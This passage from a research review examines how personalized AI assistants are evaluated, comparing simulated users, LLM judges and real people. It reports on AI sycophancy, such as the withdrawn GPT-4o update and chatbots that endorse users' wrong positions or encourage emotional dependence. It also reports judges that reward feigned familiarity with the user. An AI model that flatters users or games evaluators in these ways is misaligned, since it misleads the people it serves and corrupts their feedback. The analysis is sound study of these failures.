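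Kirk and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score some conversations for sycophancy three times, and its scores were very consistent. That doesn't show that a person would score them the same way. Some of what it scored as excessive agreement might have been appropriate support, particularly in conversations about emotional wellbeing.

The increases were modest, and even the personalized model, the most sycophantic of the four, averaged only 3.1 out of 10. But the results show how ratings can reinforce a trait. Participants' choices in 2023 trained the models to be more agreeable, and in 2025 the same people rated them higher for it. Any test that uses ratings as the ground truth would count this as an improvement. PRISM-X did not measure whether the more agreeable models benefited anyone.

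### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues also repeated the experiment with simulated users, which researchers often use because they are cheaper than people. GPT-4o played each participant, using their demographic details, self-description and statement about how an AI should behave. In one version, it read the participant's four conversations and then ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them.

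The simulated users predicted the models' overall popularity well, and their estimates of how often people would rank each model first were off by about one percentage point. When GPT-4o used its own conversations, it ranked all four models in the same order as people did. When it read the real conversations instead, it swapped the personalized and pooled models, which people had barely distinguished.

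Predicting what one person would prefer was much harder.

| Source of the ranking | Identified the person's favourite | Pairs of models in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 50% |
| Simulated user, own conversations | 32.3% | 56% |
| Simulated user, real conversations | 40.1% | 61% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% | about 79% |

Always guessing the personalized model would have identified a participant's favourite about 31% of the time, nearly as often as the simulated users that held their own conversations. The profiles these simulated users were given therefore seem to have provided almost no information about the individual. Simulated users that read the real conversations did better, but a transcript contains clues that a profile doesn't, such as a participant's annoyed reply.

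GPT-4o could predict the averages because it shared many of people's general preferences. It favoured longer, more specific and more sycophantic answers about as strongly as people did. The order of the models also heavily influenced its rankings. In its own conversations, it ranked the first model best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%, while people chose each position 23% to 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order, so this bias cancelled out over 1,855 comparisons, but it could still determine the result of any single comparison.

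The simulated users also conversed differently from the real ones. They preferred general policy debates such as universal basic income, whereas people also raised abortion, the war in Gaza and recent news. GPT-5.4 rated their messages as much less natural (2.3 out of 10, versus 7.3) and more flattering towards the AI (3.4, versus 1.2). They also tended to recite their profiles. Starting them with the real person's opening message didn't make their rankings more accurate.

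When a real participant's message was one point more sycophantic, the fine-tuned models' replies were about 0.15 points more sycophantic, but with simulated users they were 0.08 points less sycophantic. A simulation could therefore mislead a developer about whether flattery builds up over a conversation.

### Why simulated and human tests of P-DPO differ

When Li and colleagues introduced P-DPO, they also tested it by using GPT-4o to simulate PRISM participants. In a test with 70 simulated participants, the personalized model won 65.4% of comparisons with a pooled one. Real people in PRISM-X preferred the personalized model only 51% of the time.

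GPT-4o's judgments in PRISM-X also showed little difference between the two models, so the use of simulated users may not explain why the results differ. The scoring may explain more, because Li and colleagues counted a tie as a win for both sides. If 31% of the comparisons were ties, two equally good models would each win 65.4%. Their simulated users also had more information, including the person's feedback on the conversation in question and their ratings of other answers. The result also varied between samples, as a smaller test of the same model with 20 participants gave 51.3%.

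Simulated users have shown similar problems outside personalization. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who used AI agents to complete tasks. The simulators gave more positive feedback than people did, and they were so cooperative that agents looked more successful than they were with people.

The errors don't always favour the AI, however. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared how often agents succeeded with simulated users and with real American users. On the hardest tasks, agents never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded with 30.8% of real ones. On moderately difficult tasks, they succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users and 39% with real ones. Because the direction of the error varied with difficulty, a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

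GPT-4o with a written profile is a fairly simple simulator, and better ones exist. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) tested specially trained simulators on 909 conversations in which people had used an AI for maths tutoring or writing documents. At every model size, the trained simulators' ratings correlated better with the people's own ratings than prompted simulators' ratings did. The conversations come from SimulatorArena, a benchmark on which simulators with user profiles had already ranked AI assistants much as people do. *MirrorBench* (2026) points out that SimulatorArena's two types of task are narrow.

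Neither result shows that a simulator can stand in for a particular person. PRISM-X showed that ranking assistants correctly requires only knowledge of average tastes. A simulator can also predict conversation ratings fairly well by detecting wrong maths explanations, because these would annoy almost any student. Swapping the simulators' profiles would show whether the simulators predict individual tastes at all.

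## How people and LLM judges rate personalized answers

Participants in PRISM-X judged answers from a model trained on their own ratings. In most tests of personalization, someone else judges the answers, often an LLM that reads a description of the user and rates how well an answer suits that description.

Suppose Dorota's assistant opens a reply with "As a nursing student, you'll know how much accuracy matters" and then gives the same solution it would give anyone. A judge that looks for traces of her profile in the text will prefer this reply to a plain hint that never mentions her studies, even though the hint follows her custom instructions and might help her more in June.

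### High scores without any information about the user

Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, had an LLM judge rate answers that could not have been personalized. Two Qwen3.5 models answered 100 prompts without information about a user. The larger model also answered them under two extra instructions, one to write as if it knew the user well and one to write warmly. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated each answer from 1 to 10 for quality and for personalization. It rated personalization once with no description of a user, once with a random list of traits and once with a synthetic persona.

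| Answers from | Quality | Personalization, no description | Personalization, traits | Personalization, persona | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model (27B) | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 | 5.52 |
| Smaller model (0.8B) | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 | 5.40 |
| Larger model, "knows the user" | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 | 5.42 |
| Larger model, warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 | 5.48 |

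The judge scored the larger model above the smaller one on all three personalization measures, so its scores seem to reflect general quality rather than personal fit. Spohn and colleagues compared only two models, too few to show how this bias grows with model size.

Pretending to know the user made the answers worse but raised the first personalization score from 1.90 to 8.89. That jump isn't entirely the judge's fault, since a judge with no description can't tell that the familiarity is fake. When the judge had a description to check against, the pretence still raised the score, but by much less. (Averages below 1 suggest that the judge sometimes strayed outside its scale.)

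The balanced score removes both biases. The judge rates ten aspects of style, such as how casual or persuasive an answer is. For each aspect, a virtual coin toss decides whether a rating of $s$ counts as $s$ or as $11 - s$. The expected score is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}(11 - s) = 5.5$$

for any answer written without knowledge of the user, however biased the judge. All four scores came out close to 5.5.

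The APM benchmark applies this idea to simulated users. Each user writes in a certain manner, such as enthusiastically, and a hidden random rule links that manner to a preferred style of answer. Enthusiastic users might prefer persuasive answers in one run and dislike them in the next. Systems learn the rule from other users' scores, then have to recognize a new user's manner from a few messages. A system that ignores those messages wins half its comparisons on average, no matter how well it writes. With the 27B model, the best of the main methods won 64% of comparisons that weren't ties. A version that knew each user's strongest preference won 74%.

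Winning 64% is good evidence that the method learned something from the users' messages. But the random rules also remove patterns that may exist among real users. If terse writers tend to like terse answers, an assistant should use that, but doing so earns no credit on APM. The users are also all synthetic, so the benchmark can't show whether a real person would like the result.

### From chat history to a personalized answer

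Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, split personalization into three steps: extracting facts about the user, choosing the facts that matter for a new question, and using them in the answer. Three crowdworkers, not the users themselves, judged the results of every step. The chat histories came from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers grouped them by IP address, so one "user" could be several people sharing a connection.

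In the first step, Llama 3.3 70B listed facts and preferences that each history seemed to reveal. The crowdworkers checked 1,983 of these, some from WildChat and some from three synthetic datasets. The share they doubted or rejected was about 22 percentage points higher for the real WildChat conversations than for the synthetic ones. GPT-5.4 sorted the problems by type, and more than half were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user is learning French. In another 16%, Llama treated the content of a task as a fact about the user, as when it inferred from a request for a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience.

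Many of these errors can be fixed. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to flag doubtful facts and sent them back for revision to the model that had extracted them. In a small test of 250 facts, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

For the second step, the researchers paired the WildChat profiles with 41 questions from a separate dataset and asked crowdworkers and language models which profile facts should affect each answer. Each crowdworker marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while five language models marked 40% to 60%. One small model, outside that group of five, marked the fact that a user is creative as relevant to explaining the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

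On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the language models agreed with each other at 0.60, the people with each other at 0.43, and the models with the people at only 0.30. Much of this gap arises because the models marked more facts as relevant than the people did. A model that marked half of the facts, including every one that a person had marked, would still reach only 0.40 agreement with that person. The instructions may also have led the models to mark more facts, because they defined a fact as relevant if it would affect the answer in any way. Training a small model on the crowdworkers' judgments made it much more selective, and it then agreed with them more than any of the five larger models did.

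### Personalized answers that strangers judged no better

In the third step, the five models wrote answers using only the facts that most crowdworkers had marked as relevant. The crowdworkers compared each personalized answer with a generic one, one fact at a time, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalized answer). They judged the personalized answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases.

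That figure includes ties, so it doesn't mean people usually preferred the generic answer. The average rating was 3.18, slightly in favour of personalization on a scale where 3 is neutral. Personalized answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly better than generic ones, while those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 scored slightly worse.

The same five models also acted as judges.

| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with the average human rating |
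|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Every LLM judge overrated personalization, Llama most of all, yet Llama's ratings also correlated most strongly with people's. Llama could therefore help a developer somewhat in choosing between two personalized answers, but it is not a reliable judge of whether personalization is worthwhile at all.

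Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models on the human ratings, and these reached correlations of only about 0.3. This sounds poor, but the crowdworkers' own ratings correlated with each other at just 0.325. If $r$ is the correlation between any two raters, and their errors are independent, a fourth crowdworker's ratings should correlate with the average of the first three at

$$\frac{3r}{\sqrt{3 + 6r}}$$

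which is about 0.44. A perfect predictor of what such raters think on average would reach about 0.77. So the best judges and reward models were somewhat worse than one more stranger, and strangers were not very good at this either. The reward models were also small and had only 367 averaged ratings to learn from.

The scores are inflated partly because some judges reward an answer for mentioning the user. Several open-weight models gave higher ratings to answers with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning". Such phrases changed the crowdworkers' ratings by only 0.03 points, and Claude rated answers containing them 0.39 points lower. Models that mentioned the user more often in their own answers also rewarded such mentions more as judges, though a pattern across five models is only suggestive.

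The study can't show whether the personalized answers suited the users, because the people behind the profiles didn't ask the questions or see the answers. Zhang and colleagues accept that users should ideally judge the answers themselves.

### What onlookers can judge

People are much better at telling whether an answer respects something the user has clearly said. *PersEvalBench* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) contains 403 synthetic conversation histories, each with one correct and one faulty answer to a final request. In one history, a user first insists on online-only options and later prefers a hybrid format. An answer can go wrong by ignoring the new preference or by sticking to the old requirement. The judge decides whether each answer uses the history properly, uses too little of it, or uses something that shouldn't apply.

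On a shared subset, people recognized 94.4% of the answers that used too little of the user's history, while the best LLM judge with a reported score recognized 63.9%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 36 such answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. LLM judges often mistook the problem for its opposite. In 26.6% of their verdicts on these answers, they said the answer had used something it shouldn't have. Highlighting the relevant parts of the history barely helped, which suggests that the judges could find the information but misjudged what it implied.

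How often a judge rejects correct answers also matters. Kimi K2.5 caught 66.5% of all errors but rejected 24.6% of the correct answers, while DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 62.5% and rejected 10.9%.

Other researchers have reported much better agreement between LLM judges and people. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), an LLM judge matched the majority choice of human annotators in 90% of cases. The annotators were nine computer science graduate students, who made 419 judgments about which answer was more personalized and useful for a given profile. The answers came from small models before and after fine-tuning, so the differences may have been easy to see. The students weren't the users, so the result shows only that the judge can replace third-party annotators.

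Agreement among LLM judges is even weaker evidence. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), LLM judges agreed with each other on all of the few personalized prompts, while people agreed with each other 40% of the time and with the judges 50% of the time. The researchers had picked items with high consensus, and they call the result inconclusive. Their annotators found it hard to judge for someone whose preferences they might not share.

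Liu and colleagues' annotators had less of this problem because the history determined the right answer. If Dorota has asked for hints, anyone can see that a full solution ignores her request, but it is much harder for a stranger to tell whether she would find a particular hint useful.

### Researchers judging reports written for them

Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, asked users themselves about personalized answers. They built MyScholarQA, a research assistant that writes a profile of the user from a few papers, suggests ways to tailor its answer to a question, and then writes a long, cited report that follows the suggestions the user has approved.

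The first tests of the system used simulated users and an LLM judge. The judge found 97% of the statements in the system's profiles consistent with the papers they cited. Given a simulated user's profile, it also preferred the personalized suggestions to generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons, depending on which model had written them. But when five real users tried an early version, they liked about 60% of the personalized suggestions and about 60% of the generic ones. All five preferred the personalized report to a generic one, but they had chosen the suggestions that shaped it, so some of its appeal may come from that choice rather than from the profile.

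The main study consisted of 90-minute interviews with 21 computer science researchers who already used such tools. Each brought five papers and three questions of their own. They were satisfied with 73% of the profile statements, suggestions and parts of reports that they judged. An author sorted the complaints about the rest, and these nine faults were the most common:

| Output | Fault | Share of complaints about that output |
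|---|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | A general claim that holds for only some of the papers | 17.9% |
| Profile | A habit that everyone in the field shares | 12.8% |
| Profile | A false contrast ("You are X, not Y") | 12.2% |
| Suggestion | Too narrow | 43.8% |
| Suggestion | Too far from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Too vague | 38.0% |
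| Report | Unwanted style or format | 25.3% |
| Report | Part of an approved suggestion ignored | 22.8% |

Several of the faults in the profiles were statements that matched the papers but were wrong about the participant. Participants could bring papers they admired but hadn't written, which made such mistakes more likely. Some complaints depended on facts that only the participant knew. For example, 8.3% of the complaints about profiles were about accurate statements on topics the participant didn't care about.

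Balepur and colleagues conclude that their earlier tests could not detect any of the nine faults. This seems too strong for the last fault, because those tests measured how often reports followed the suggestions (83% of the time). The tests also checked whether suggestions conflicted with the question, which overlaps with straying too far from it.

They then checked whether LLM judges could have predicted the complaints. For each output a user disliked, they added two that the same user liked. Four judges received the same material as the user, along with six examples, and predicted the user's verdict. Always guessing "liked" would be right 67% of the time, and no judge did significantly better. Changing the number of examples or simplifying the instructions didn't help.

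A judge can fail this demanding test and still provide some useful information. A judge that flagged half of the disliked outputs and a quarter of the liked ones would also be right 67% of the time, but the user would dislike half of the outputs it flagged, compared with a third of all outputs. The users would probably also change some of their verdicts if they rated the outputs again, as people did when, after three days, they re-rated answers that used stored facts about them. The experiment shows that these judges can't replace the users, but they might still help find outputs worth checking.

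Studies like this one are rare. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 31 personalization papers from ACL 2025, a major language-technology conference, and found only two in which real users evaluated answers personalized for them. Their own study covers one tool and one profession. Satisfaction during an interview is also a response rating, and doesn't show that the reports improved anyone's research.

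### Answers tailored to somebody else

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a more favourable headline result, with people preferring a personalized assistant 62% of the time. The assistant speaks up without being asked, for example to offer a reminder. The researchers trained it on the simulated daily lives and preferences of 1,000 synthetic personas.

In one study, 34 people read short illustrated stories about everyday situations, each with two possible messages from an assistant. One message came from a personalized assistant and the other from a baseline without personalization. Each participant judged ten pairs and picked the message that felt more appropriate for the situation. The personalized messages reflected the preferences of synthetic personas rather than those of the participants, who didn't know the personas' identities or histories.

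The 62% therefore can't show that personalization helped the people who gave the ratings. Many people will like an assistant that waits for a good moment and asks before acting. The personalized assistant had also learned from about 100,000 examples of when and how to interrupt. If the baseline was the same model without this training, as in the simulations, the training alone could explain the preference. Xuan and colleagues treat the figure as descriptive. Even if all 340 choices were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 67%, and it should be wider because the same people and stories recur.

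The result is also compatible with Zhang and colleagues' 54.6%, because they counted ties against personalization, whereas Xuan and colleagues made people choose. If a fifth of Zhang and colleagues' verdicts were ties, personalized answers would have won 57% of the rest.

The same 34 people completed a second experiment immediately afterwards. It is more relevant to personal fit because the assistant could adapt to each person's feedback.

 

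Participants rated the assistant and commented on it after each of ten more illustrated situations. The assistant adapted to this feedback every time for one group, in every other situation for a second, and never for a third. On average, participants whose assistant always adapted gave higher ratings for trust, comfort, satisfaction and how well the assistant had adapted than those whose assistant never did. Ratings from the group with alternating adaptation were generally in between. Some participants described fewer interruptions during focused work, or shorter messages after they had asked for brevity.

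With about 11 people per group, the differences could be due to chance, and Xuan and colleagues treat them as tentative. The situations were also imaginary, so nobody was actually interrupted at a bad time. And people may rate an assistant more highly because it visibly responds to them, even if the changes suit them no better than other changes would. Adding a group whose assistant adapted just as often, but to another participant's feedback, could help separate these explanations.

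## Sycophancy and the preference for worse answers

Users can sincerely prefer an answer that leaves them worse off, even though asking them seems safer than relying on strangers, who often misjudge whether an answer suits a user. The best-studied case is a preference for sycophancy. For example, a student named Dorota might rate an assistant that says she is ready for her exam higher than one that points out how often she misplaces the decimal point.

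### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thinks the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

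The offline tests before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in OpenAI's live trial seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Some of the company's expert testers warned that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no pre-release test tracked sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

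Response ratings and usage data therefore favoured a model that its developer withdrew within days. The episode is weaker evidence about whether the model benefited users, because OpenAI published no figures, did not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and did not report whether the model left users worse off. User feedback also helped the company notice the problem after the release.

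An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on "short-term feedback". In it, OpenAI promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to add more personalization features. Personalization would let users who dislike flattery turn it off, but it might give more flattery to users who enjoy it.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how sycophantic advice affects people, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants read either an approving reply or one that agreed with the forum.

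In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, one version of the model was instructed to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

| Effect of approving replies, compared with disapproving ones | First imagined conflict experiment | Second imagined conflict experiment | Real conflicts |
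|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +15% | +9% |

Repairing the relationship meant apologizing, trying to improve the situation or changing one's behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approving ones. In the real-conflict experiment, people who had talked to the approving model were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions, though nobody had to act on this intention.

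In the imagined conflicts, people gave higher ratings to the advice that was worse by the forum's verdict. The real conflicts had no such outside standard. The model had to approve or condemn whatever the participant had done, and some participants may have been in the right, so an apology from them would not necessarily have been an improvement. The experiments also had no neutral condition, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore can't show whether a sycophantic AI leaves people worse off than no AI.

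People whose model defended them in a real conflict rated the quality of its replies only about half a point higher, on a seven-point scale, than people whose model condemned them. By a rough calculation from the published interval, a person who got approval would rate the replies higher than a person who got disapproval about 59% of the time. Many people evidently gave criticism good ratings, but a reward model trained on enough such ratings would still learn to score approval higher.

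### Decisions with money at stake

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing comparison with no AI. Each of their 1,510 American participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in shares, how much to give a stranger, or what tax a household owes. Most of the decisions involved real money. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either didn't chat with an AI, chatted with an ordinary chatbot, or chatted with one instructed to help them feel confident about their leaning.

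Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot. If such advice pushes people further towards the side they already favour, it should widen the gap between people who lean in opposite directions. Of the 249 experts Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the ordinary chatbot would widen this gap.

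The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot had no clear effect compared with no chat (a change of −0.03, standard error 0.04). The extra sycophancy removed most of the ordinary chatbot's moderating influence on decisions, but it did not make people more extreme than they would have been without AI.

A narrower gap isn't always an improvement, since both groups may have had good reasons for their choices. On tasks with a correct answer, however, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot gave the correct answer less often.

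After each chat, participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 for usefulness and enjoyment. They also chose either the same chatbot or a different one for a later conversation. This choice took effect for a randomly selected 1% of participants, which makes it a behavioural measure, though the most anyone could lose was a few minutes with a chatbot they liked less.

| Measure | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o |
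|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Chose the same chatbot again | −1.5 percentage points | +5.3 percentage points |

People liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less. They also chose it again slightly less often, though that difference could be due to chance, so the extra sycophancy did not increase demand. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no sign that people asked for AI help mainly in tasks where it moderated them less, or that frequent AI users were easier to sway.

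These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. A person's self-respect is more likely to depend on who was to blame for a quarrel than on a tax estimate, and Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could have stronger effects on questions of identity. Cheng and colleagues also compared approval with condemnation, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with a very agreeable one. People may like agreement only up to a point.

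### Liking and wanting over a month

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found such a peak for a related trait. Kirk, who also led the PRISM studies, had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activations to create five versions, from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user.

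People liked the moderately relationship-seeking version best. In the first session, they rated relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the others. A developer who relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated how much people would like a relationship-seeking model a few weeks later. People rated the two kinds of version about equally helpful throughout.

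Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking, the pleasure people get from an experience, from wanting, the urge to continue it. As liking faded, signs of wanting grew. People with relationship-seeking versions of the AI felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average. This sadness increased over the month, mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also became more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future, by about 6 points compared with the other group. Meanwhile, people felt less and less understood.

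For 23% of participants, wanting rose while liking fell. Kirk and colleagues estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one would lead one more of them to show this pattern. That estimate is uncertain because it depends on trends in each person's few weekly answers.

Most of the evidence for wanting is also self-reported. In the trial's one behavioural test, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI at the end. Although 44% did so, relationship-seeking versions did not get significantly more goodbyes on average than relationship-avoiding ones.

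The trial measured benefit with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. After a month, relationship-seeking versions made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). People felt a little better straight after talking to them, but this effect also faded. In this trial, then, approval was neither positively nor negatively related to lasting benefit. The null result comes from short daily chats in a general population, so it is weak evidence about people in crisis or those who talk to an AI for hours.

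The trial randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional matters or British politics with an AI. The people who discussed emotional matters liked the AI more at first, but after a month their emotional health was slightly worse than the politics group's, by 0.06 standard deviations. A company that measured only return visits could miss this kind of harm, as platforms with engagement-ranked feeds do.

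### Medical advice that people expect

People can also prefer a worse answer that doesn't flatter them. In Raghunath, Thies and Jain's *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), 100 adults on a campus in Bangalore compared two chatbots' advice for a cold, a toddler's viral diarrhoea and a tension headache. The chatbots made the same diagnosis, but one recommended treatment that followed clinical guidelines, while the other recommended what patients in India often get instead: an antibiotic for the cold, an antidiarrhoeal drug for the toddler and an injection for the headache.

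Most participants said they would accept advice from the chatbot that departed from the guidelines. The better answer is clearer here than in most preference studies, because antibiotics do not treat colds and guidelines advise against antidiarrhoeal drugs for children under two.

Another 100 people compared the same chatbot that departed from guidelines with one that added a short explanation to the guideline-based advice. The explanation for the cold was that antibiotics treat bacterial infections. With these explanations, preferences shifted towards the guideline-based advice. Many people in the first group probably wanted effective treatment but were mistaken about what it was, like the workers who believed that their employer's stock was safe. However, any explanation might have made the chatbot seem more trustworthy, and nobody in the study was choosing a treatment for a real illness.

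A reward model fitted to the first group's choices would have learned to recommend antibiotics for colds. It could still have predicted held-back choices from the same people very accurately, as long as no one had explained the difference to them.

### Ratings of real conversations

Experiments control what people see, but their conversations are short and partly artificial. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, searched real conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a conspiracy theory or write every message a user sends to a partner. Among 1.5 million conversations in December 2025, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential for any one of the three kinds of distortion.

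Sharma and colleagues then analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

The pattern was different when the conversation contained signs that a distortion had actually happened. Ratings were still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had judged or acted against their own values. The low ratings are partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by users' expressions of regret. But the contrast makes sense, since people can't mark an answer down for an error they haven't noticed. Collecting ratings after people know the outcome would avoid some of this problem.

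The higher ratings don't prove that people prefer answers that could distort their judgment. Someone who already trusts Claude may both let it make more decisions and rate it more generously. People also choose which conversations to rate, and the data don't show how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer.

### Fitting a model to one person's approval

Personalization could make sycophancy worse for the users who reward it most. Suppose an honest answer has a quality of 3 and a flattering one 1.5. Half of users rate answers by quality alone, and the other half add 2 points for flattery. A pooled model learns roughly the average bonus of 1 point, so it scores the flattering answer at 2.5 and gives everyone the honest one.

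A personalized model learns each user's own bonus for flattery. For users who enjoy flattery, it scores the flattering answer at 3.5 and picks it. Its pairwise accuracy is higher than the pooled model's, but half the users now get a worse answer.

A pooled model can also flatter more people than a personalized one. If 80% of users added 2 points for flattery, the average bonus would be 1.6. The pooled model would then score the flattering answer at 3.1 and give it to everyone, while a personalized model would give it only to the 80%. Personalization doesn't have to increase the total amount of flattery, but it directs flattery to the people who respond to it, who may also be the easiest to mislead.

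The most direct evidence comes from PRISM-X, where the model fitted to individuals' ratings was the most sycophantic of the four by a small margin. Other studies personalize differently, by giving a model information about the user in its prompt. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 language models on 3,298 messages that invited undue agreement, each written for a particular invented user. Putting that user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The paper counts agreement as inappropriate only when the user's claim calls for correction or qualification.

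Knowledge of the individual can't fully explain this increase, because a conversation with a different invented user also made the models agree more. Long analytical text about no one in particular slightly reduced agreement. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles increased agreement in some models but not in Llama 4 Scout, possibly because that model was poor at building them. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it generally does. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model a memory of earlier chats had no clear effect on people's wellbeing or how much they liked the model.

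Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small language model using LLM judges, whose scoring criteria either emphasized or suppressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. Emphasizing these values increased inappropriate agreement by 3 percentage points. The researchers had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased agreement and sometimes reduced it. Methods such as SynthesizeMe give LLM judges a similar description of what a user values, so a persona describing a user who loves supportive replies might encourage flattery too. None of these studies fitted a reward model to one person's approval and then measured whether that person was worse off.

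### Preferences that track benefit

Many preferences are a good guide to what helps people. Clear, relevant and correct answers usually get better ratings and are more useful. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants were more likely to ask for AI help with tasks that were complex or had a correct answer, where help could be most valuable. In PRISM-X, length and specificity explained more of the fine-tuned models' appeal than flattery did.

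Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that human preference data favor agreeable answers less than critics often assume. They compared how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three datasets.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (website visitors) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
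| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user's claim was valid and agreeing was the right response. Chatbot Arena, whose votes also supply part of PersonalRewardBench, was an important exception. When its users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 23 percentage points more often than it was less agreeable. For valid factual claims, the margin was 14 points. Cheng and colleagues also found a preference for undeserved approval in conversations about moral or interpersonal matters. In Community Alignment, the margin for invalid moral or interpersonal claims was slightly negative, so the preference isn't universal.

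Users' approval of an answer seems least reliable when they can't check it or when it includes a judgment about them. In these cases, it is also hard for a personalized reward model to identify which preference led to a choice. A user may choose a worked solution partly because it shows the units on every line, which helps her avoid mistakes, and partly because it spares her the calculation. Learning either preference can help the model predict her other clicks more accurately.

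## Better ground truths for personalization

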